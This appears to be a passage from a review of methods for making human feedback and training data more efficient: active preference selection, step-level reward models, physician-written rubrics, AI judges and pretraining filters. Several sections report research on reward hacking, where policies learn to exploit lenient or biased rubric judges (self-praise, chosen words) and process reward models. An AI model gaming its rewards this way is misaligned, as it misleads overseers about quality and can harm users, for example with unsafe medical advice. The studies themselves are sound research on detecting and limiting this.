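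Outsiders cannot easily check the result either. Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. They omit the size of the nudge and the strength of the penalty, and the prompts are internal to Google. This matters because the saving is measured against an offline method that the same team built, and tuning that method badly would inflate the saving. The team did let offline RLHF keep its best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest win rate on the 1,000 prompts set aside for choosing settings, which favors the offline method. But the team says it developed all four algorithms by trial and error, and how much effort went into tuning each one is unknown.

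### When random pairs do just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active with random selection and found almost no benefit from active selection. The researchers used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B). For helpfulness and harmlessness, they used 10,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. For general instructions, they used 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses rated by AI. The labels came from reward models or GPT-5 models, and both selection methods had the same number of labels.

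The active rule first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy's own responses are least predictable. From these, it then selects the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable training has made each response.

With a strong reward model as the judge, policies beat their starting versions in 50–60% of comparisons under both active and random selection, with no meaningful difference between the two. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random for Qwen3-1.7B. Active selection also made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long.

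Active selection did help where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety-specific reward model, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy rose by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Win rates can fail to reveal such collapses. Policies trained against a small, weak judge often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on the benchmarks. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates, so readers cannot tell whether their models lost other abilities.

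The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Both of Oh and colleagues' methods were online, so they didn't test the advantage of online over offline training, which may account for much of DeepMind's tenfold saving. Their result is more fairly compared with DeepMind's test of the information-directed method against online RLHF with random pairs.

The selection rules also measure different things. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many ways to write one, even if the reward model can predict exactly which poems people like. DeepMind's ensemble measures uncertainty about which response the rater will choose, and a label can reduce that uncertainty.

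How the models learn could also matter. DPO learns only from labelled pairs, while a separate reward model can apply what it learned from one choice to many other responses, as it does in DeepMind's method. Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results from online training without a reward model. They also had up to 200,000 choices, while Oh and colleagues had 10,000 examples. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

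### Uncertain pairs or contrasting pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules in the same pipeline. Thirty open models from 12 families answered each prompt, an ensemble much like DeepMind's estimated the quality of the answers, and a language model judged the pair that the rule selected. The researchers then used each finished dataset to train both an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and a separate reward model. The table shows five of the rules. The DPO column gives the gain in average score on four benchmarks, from a base of 50.6 points, and the last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, from a base of 29.0.

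| Rule | Pairs it favours | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None in particular | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain winner | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that are both probably good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One probably good, one probably bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |

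InfoMax is the closest of these to DeepMind's rule, and for DPO it did worse than choosing at random. For the reward model it did 1.9 points better than random, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The team designed the two rules in the last rows, which select pairs with a clear contrast. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

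Contrast probably matters so much for DPO because, when both answers are good, DPO still pushes one of them down, based on a label that may be little more than noise. DeepMind's method partly avoids this problem. The rater judges the uncertain pair, but the policy also trains on a contrasting pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This would explain how a rule based on uncertainty could succeed there and fail here, although InfoMax's small gain for reward models is weak support for it.

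Oh and colleagues' rule also selected for large gaps but brought no advantage. Their candidates all came from a single small model, whereas thirty models of very different abilities produce answers that differ much more in quality. Melikidze and colleagues' method saves labels but takes more computing, since every model has to answer every prompt. It is therefore worthwhile when labels are the main expense.

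A developer can also choose which prompts to use, which Asghari and colleagues leave to future work. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to each prompt and measure how much a reward model's predicted choices vary from pair to pair. Unlike DeepMind's variance, this variance can be high even if the reward model is certain about every pair. It is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets similar answers each time, and high for a question about hacking a computer, which can get either a refusal or instructions. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of DPO's update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so dividing the variance by eight halves the upper limit on the update.

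Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts by this measure gave better results on two benchmarks than training on all of them. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations, but UltraFeedback's labels come from AI. The result is evidence for choosing prompts with contrasting responses, but it doesn't yet show that this saves human work.

### Active selection with a biased AI judge

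If an AI judge replaces the human rater, active selection can worsen the effect of the judge's biases. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 percentage points on factual questions and underrates them by 10 points on creative ones. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the average error is zero, so checking only the average would miss the bias. If a selection rule then picks three factual questions for every creative one, the judge overrates long answers by 5 points on average, and the reward model learns to favour length.

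Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that this can happen even with a judge that was well calibrated on the original mix of comparisons. To correct for this, they estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together, using some trusted human labels. Their selection rule gives less weight to a comparison if the judge's bias could explain the result just as well as human preferences could. It also favours comparisons that would change what the policy does.

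They tested the rule on almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 AI judges, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from a judge. The main measure was regret, the loss from following the learned reward instead of one fitted to separate human votes. Regret was 29.1% lower than with the same kind of design without the bias adjustment, and 59% lower than with random selection. A rule based on entropy had nearly three times the regret of random selection. But rewards learned with the adjusted rule predicted people's choices in new comparisons only slightly more accurately than those learned with random selection (58.27% versus 58.22%).

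## Grading steps and written criteria instead of whole answers

Even a well-chosen comparison between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. A doctor may spend ten minutes on two long answers, notice a wrong dose in one and a missing warning in the other, and then record only which answer was better overall. The reward model has to infer the reasons from thousands of other comparisons.

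Suppose a model writes ten-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, and 95% of them contain a mistake. Grading a whole solution right or wrong gives 0.29 bits of information on average, because the grade is nearly always "wrong". If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, marking its position adds 3.2 bits on average. A rater who checks the reasoning has to find the mistake anyway, so marking it takes almost no extra time.

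Developers have tried to record more of what experts notice by collecting a label for each step of an answer, or by having experts write criteria that a language model can apply to any number of answers.

### Labels for each step

Lambert's textbook treats comparisons as the standard form of human feedback, but OpenAI tested more detailed feedback on competition mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared an outcome reward model, which learns whether a solution's final answer is correct, with a process reward model, which learns whether each step is correct. A version of GPT-4 not trained with RLHF wrote the solutions, one step per line.

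Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were technically valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they faced hidden checks during the work.

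Lightman and colleagues chose most of the solutions by active learning. They looked for solutions that the current process reward model had scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the model must have missed at least one mistake in each. They retrained the model on the new labels between rounds.

The score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. Eight steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.92, but if one of them is 0.40 instead, the score falls to 0.37. Multiplying also slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82, and twenty score 0.67.

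The process reward model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 candidates per problem. It beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On recent school and competition exams that could not have been in GPT-4's pretraining data, it picked a correct solution from 100 candidates for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

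The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which much smaller models all trained on the same solutions. Their large process reward model labelled these solutions in place of humans. Training on step labels gave better results than training on whole-solution labels at every dataset size. The large model's whole-solution labels also worked better than checking final answers, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. Choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

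This is good evidence that step labels contain more usable information per solution. It is less clear that they are worth the money, because a program can check the final answers to these problems almost for free. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, on grade-school mathematics, found similar final accuracy with step labels and final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to their larger set of step labels.

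They also used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The reward model could still accept wrong steps. In one problem about swapping coloured balls between two bags, it accepted a step that counted five favourable outcomes where there were ten. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would reward a policy for producing more steps like that one.

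### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also concluded that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the reward model complicates the whole process. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, with rules that checked only the answer and the format.

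Lightman and colleagues had anticipated that rewarding only answers could make reasoning hard to read, and argued that step labels would keep it readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this problem in R1-Zero, whose reasoning also mixed languages. To fix both problems, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language.

A common formula for step rewards helps explain why exploitation is a concern. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets each step's reward to the logarithm of its probability of being correct, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, an extra step can never raise the total, and a policy can gain by merging steps or leaving out doubtful ones. The textbook also warns that a policy may learn to write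 steps that sound correct.

### Step rewards without human labels

Work from 2025 and 2026 has revived step rewards, mostly by removing the need for human labellers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a widely used method in which a model continues a partial solution many times and a program checks the final answers. If six of eight continuations from the end of step 3 succeed, but only one of eight from the end of step 4, then step 4 probably contains a mistake. This measures the model's chance of finishing successfully, which can differ from whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore defines the two separately. It marks only the first wrong step, because it is unclear what "correct" means for later steps.

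A method called PRIME removes the separate labelling stage. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it derives step rewards from labels on final results and updates the reward model with the policy's latest solutions. This resolves DeepSeek's objection about labelling and makes retraining the reward model part of normal training, but the step rewards can still be wrong.

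Other methods limit what a policy can gain from a faulty step reward. The same survey describes one for code that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) also uses a verifier to control step rewards, and cites evidence that policies exploit process reward models when trained on them directly. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) goes further, basing the reward on the outcome and using step scores only to decide where an agent should make more attempts.

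Learned step scores may not carry over well to new problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually fail on mathematics harder than the two standard problem sets used to develop them. Most of the revived methods also need a checkable final answer or a test, so they don't help with questions that have neither, such as one about chest pain.

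### Criteria written by physicians

Medical advice rarely has one correct final answer, and its quality depends on what the reply includes and leaves out. HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria that physicians wrote for replies to 5,000 realistic health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger set of medical tests, reports 262 physicians from 60 countries and 48,562 distinct criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

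Most criteria apply to one conversation and cover such things as accuracy, completeness and whether the reply takes the person's situation into account. Another 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, apply across conversations and cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the criteria for 3,474 HealthBench questions to grade Google's AI Overviews. About 70% of those criteria described content a reply should include, and the rest described content it should avoid.

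Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available. Scores below zero count as zero (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, which is a modest standard because experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so when graders disagreed, there was usually no majority to settle it.

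Written criteria are useful for training because they can be applied to new answers. If a physician writes that a reply to a question must mention a drug interaction, that criterion can be used to check every future reply to the question. A recorded choice between two replies applies only to those two, and an improving model soon stops writing replies like them.

### Turning criteria into a reward

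Two months after HealthBench appeared, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used criteria of this kind in reinforcement learning (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025). They worked for Scale AI, a data supplier with an obvious interest in the subject. Because physician-written rubrics are scarce, they had OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

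The reward is the weight of the criteria that a reply meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights).

Essential criteria weigh 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For pitfalls, a reply earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. Suppose one invented reply carefully calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, while another recommends 150 mEq in two sentences and explains the risk, without any calculation.

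| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Full-dose reply | Short, safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why only part is given at first | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Half met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
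| Calls the acidosis severe and in need of caution | 0.3 | Half met | Not met |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The short reply scores 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. The full-dose reply scores 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 under a strict judge, which rejects half-met criteria, and 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 under a lenient judge, which accepts them. Training with the lenient judge would therefore favour the full-dose reply, which is dangerous.

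Gunjal and colleagues also tried a simpler method in which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each reply one rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. With either method, the open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 replies to each question, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### What the rubrics added

When the judge used a rubric to give a single rating, HealthBench scores were up to 31% higher in relative terms than with the main baseline, the same judge without a rubric. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7% higher. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information".

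A smaller experiment compared ways a developer can use expert knowledge, with training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without help | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
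| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

An expert's answer helped least when the model imitated it, more when it guided a judge, and most when it was used to write a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beats rating with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. The table also doesn't establish that models write better rubrics than physicians. An apparently similar set-up with model-written rubrics scored 37.2% in another of their experiments, so a gap of one point could easily be noise.

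The weights contributed little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfall criteria were poor, because writing good ones means predicting how a model will fail. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so having a broad range of criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them.

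A more serious concern is that GPT-4o-mini produced both the training rewards and the final HealthBench scores, so a model that learned to exploit its grading mistakes would raise both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because that benchmark's questions have known answers.

### Written principles and AI help for raters

Rubric training extends an older idea. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without collecting any human labels about harm. Instead, a language model judged responses against a short list of written principles. Anthropic still used human feedback to teach helpfulness. It wanted rules that people could inspect and that it could change without paying for new labels. It also wanted to study whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems.

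Constitutional AI applies the same principles to every prompt, while a rubric applies to only one. Gunjal and colleagues' fixed list performed poorly, which suggests that general principles lose too much detail in medicine, although they may suit harmlessness, where the same few concerns recur. Constitutional AI uses its principles to guide a judge, which is different from training a model on the text of a constitution.

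An AI judge can also help a human rater instead of replacing one. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write comments on problems in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The model also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. Critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

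But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. This division of labour is useful when expert time is scarce, because checking a specific complaint is usually quicker than searching a whole answer for faults.

### Learning the letter of the rubric

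The bicarbonate dose example showed how a lenient judge can reverse a ranking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against such a judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same replies against the same rubrics.

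With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

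HealthBench scores, which were not used in this training, were consistent with the panel's results. They peaked at 0.293 under the weak judge and then lost a quarter of the gain, while under the strong judge they reached 0.316 and were still rising when training ended. This casts some doubt on the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, although those runs used different training data and may have stopped before the decline.

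The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In some, it marked a criterion with several parts as met when the reply met only some of them, as in the full-dose reply. In others, it gave credit for claims the reply had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

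### Judges with biases of their own

Mahmoud and colleagues' judges misread criteria, but a judge can also reward features that no criterion mentions. These biases are hard to study because a real judge has several at once, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as a particular word, a blessing, a fixed format or praise for itself.

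Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. On a set of instruction-following tasks, this took about 116 training steps for the preferred words and 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues found that policies learned a bias sooner if the rewarded feature tended to appear in good replies anyway, because training then reinforced both together. This evidence is tentative because it comes from six runs, but it suggests that the most natural-looking biases may be learned first.

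Training on HealthBench with the unmodified judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some models that had learned a shortcut hardly declined on Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses an AI judge, perhaps because its judge rewarded the same tricks. A bonus of 0.5 is much cruder than most real biases, so the experiments are better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it happens.

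Judges also favour their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, which left no room for differences of taste. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a reply that failed a criterion if the reply was their own. On HealthBench, this bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

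### What a list leaves out

Better judges cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its reply to the starting model's for 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel of three models preferred the starting model's reply for 78.4% of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

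Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something carried only 8.6%. An expert can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or irrelevant. As a result, the policy wrote longer replies with more claims, including more false ones.

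HealthBench's physicians wrote more prohibitions, but criteria that reward a reply for including something still carry 76.1% of the weight there. Its scoring rule does at least allow severe penalties. With the point values that Gunjal and colleagues published for the bicarbonate rubric, a lenient judge would give the full-dose reply 13 of 22 positive points and subtract one for ignoring the risk of overcorrection, for a score of 0.55. Adding a criterion worth −10 for recommending the whole dose at once would cut that score to 0.09.

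Points like these need a justification. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, criticizes HealthBench for never explaining why one criterion counts for more than another, and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that modest differences in weight matter little for training, but their experiments did not include penalties large enough to outweigh everything else.

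The preference for the starting model also comes from AI judges, which may rate long replies lower than patients would. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their evidence links the content of the rubrics to the decline but doesn't prove that the content caused it. A blind comparison by physicians would better test whether the replies had got worse.

### Repairing the rubric and limiting the damage

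One response is to stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those replies were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas GPT-4o-mini's rewards gave no reason to stop.

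*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of criteria at every training step, so the rubric is never exactly the same twice. This makes it harder for the policy to tailor its replies to one list of criteria, but the method cannot penalise a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to find and repair defects in the rubrics before training starts.

Rubrics can also be combined with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a study in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the answer is right. These serve the same purpose as step labels, but as criteria that a developer can write down.

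More expert time would probably help most if spent writing the missing penalties. PRM800K became more efficient when labellers saw wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly. Physicians could similarly read high-scoring replies from a partly trained policy and write criteria that penalise the faults they find. Mahmoud and colleagues name targeted negative criteria and rubrics that change during training as next steps, but have not yet tested either.

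## Selecting and rewriting pretraining text

Rubrics and step labels help developers make good use of experts' time, but experts write only a tiny part of what a model learns from. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far more than people could check, so developers use programs to select the text and discard most of the web. Measuring the effect of this filtering requires comparing two models that differ only in their training text. Such comparisons are rare because developers who change the dataset usually also change the architecture, settings and budget.

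### A contest in which only the data vary

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a public contest to make this comparison possible. Contestants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, containing everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected before 2023. They must then train a model with the organisers' code and settings, at one of five scales from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers test each model on 53 tasks. The main score, CORE, averages the scores on 22 of these, scaled so that 0 matches guessing and 100 is a perfect result.

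To build their dataset, DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues first extract the text from each web page. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.1 and 24.5 on CORE when trained on text from two strict extraction programs, and 20.7 when trained on Common Crawl's own text files. Li and colleagues then use simple rules from an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, to remove pages that are not in English, are repetitive or contain hardly any common English words. After removing duplicates, they score the remaining pages with a classifier and keep the top 10%. This leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

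The classifier, fastText, is far simpler than a language model. It uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words on a page to estimate whether the page resembles a set of good examples or the ordinary web. Li and colleagues trained it on 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. The good examples that worked best were instructions with responses from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and top-rated answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The table compares them with other choices for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens.

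| Good examples for the classifier | CORE |
|---|---|
| Instructions and forum explanations | 41.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

Selecting pages like Wikipedia made the model worse than using no classifier. Instructions and explanations are closer to the question-answering that many of the tests require, though Wikipedia is surely better edited than a Reddit forum. As with InstructGPT's demonstrations, "better" text seems to mean text closer to the intended use. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes this idea further and selects pages by their similarity to the benchmarks.

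People were poor judges of which pages help training. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI professors and graduate students to mark about 500 random pages as good or bad, with three people judging each page. The filter that best matched their verdicts used a language model to rate each page, and it led to a CORE score of about 28.5. Several fastText classifiers matched the verdicts less well but led to scores above 31.

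At equal compute, DCLM-Baseline beat the earlier open datasets. A model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 after training on 138 billion tokens from it, while models trained on four earlier datasets scored between 34.2 (C4) and 36.9 (RefinedWeb). With twice as many tokens, the score was 48.9, compared with 41.9 for FineWeb-Edu, a dataset filtered for educational value. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the lead. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. The gain does depend on the training settings, though, as the classifier added 2.7 points at one learning rate and 4.4 at a higher one.

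The more recent *TBDFiltering* (2026) supports the general result. It trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes from scratch on 172 billion tokens from three widely used web datasets. Filtered text gave significantly better results on eight tests than text sampled at random from the same datasets. The paper's comparison with FineWeb-Edu's filter is inconclusive because the two filters relied on different language models to rate the pages.

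### Textbook-quality text in place of scale

A year before DataComp-LM, Microsoft researchers made a bolder claim for good data in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python functions. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples of public code by how much they would teach a beginner, and the researchers used a classifier trained on these ratings to filter 35 billion tokens down to about 6 billion. They added just under a billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5 and trained the model on the whole collection for about eight passes. They then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5.

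On HumanEval, a test of completing Python functions from their descriptions, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems. StarCoder, with 12 times as many parameters and a dataset of a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%.

Much of phi-1's HumanEval score came from the exercises, since it solved only 29% of the problems before training on them. Each exercise describes a function to complete, as HumanEval's problems do, so phi-1 was in effect trained on the test's format. Gunasekar and colleagues took steps to keep problems similar to HumanEval's out of the exercises, but this doesn't remove the advantage of a familiar format. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, phi-1 led StarCoder by only 3 points, compared with 17 on HumanEval. The smaller lead may mean that the exercises suited HumanEval unusually well, though other differences between the models could also explain it.

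The smaller experiments give cleaner evidence for filtering. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval after about 200 billion tokens. With the filtered code, it reached 17.7% after less than 40% as much training, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%. Good data clearly reduced the computing needed, but phi-1 still depended on scale, because the text that distinguished it came from a much larger model.

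### Why a larger run needs a looser filter

Strict filtering can leave too little text to train on without repetition, but DataComp-LM's rules hide this problem. At every scale, the pool contains 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on, so a contestant can discard 98% of the text and still never repeat a page. The largest training runs don't have this much spare text, because the web is finite. Li and colleagues also found that a more thorough search for near-duplicates would have removed 85% of DCLM-Baseline's documents, so the dataset contains less distinct text than its size suggests.

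Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model reads it R more times after the first pass, their formula makes this equivalent to

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens, where 15 is a constant they estimated from their results. The first few repetitions are nearly as good as new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion fresh tokens. Later repetitions add less and less, and the total can never exceed 16U, however long training lasts.

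Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of raw web text. A strict filter keeps the best 10 billion, and a loose one keeps 40 billion. If a token from the strict set is worth 1, suppose the average token is worth 0.6 after loose filtering and 0.3 without a filter. These values are invented. The table shows them multiplied by the results of the formula, in billions of tokens.

| Tokens read in training | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
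|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 37 | 24 | 12 |
| 100 billion | 78 | 58 | 30 |
| 400 billion | 149 | 186 | 112 |
| 4 trillion | 160 | 384 | 447 |

At 100 billion training tokens, the strict filter still works best, although the model has trained on every page ten times. The loose filter overtakes it at about 250 billion, and by 4 trillion, not filtering works best.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue that a single effective size cannot describe text of mixed quality, so they estimate how fast each quality level loses its value. They trained models that match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. When the models saw 128 million pairs in training, counting repeats, a popular filter that keeps 10% of the pool beat no filter by 7.5 points. Beyond 450 million, by which point the models had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training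 on the whole pool worked better. These models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so the turning point for language models may be quite different.

For language models, the evidence is mixed on how quickly to loosen a filter as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that the best share of text to keep grows with compute to the power of 0.25 in one collection of web text and 0.14 in another, so a run with ten times the compute should keep about 1.8 times as much of the first collection and 1.4 times as much of the second. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend after accounting for noise, and suggests that the first study found one because it relied on extrapolation.

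*Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) tests both situations by continuing the pretraining of existing models in a language they had barely been trained on. With a fixed number of training tokens, an educational subset scored 0.7 points higher overall than unselected text. When the models could train on all 100 billion tokens available, the educational subset scored lower by about the same amount. The theory predicts this reversal, but differences this small could easily be noise.

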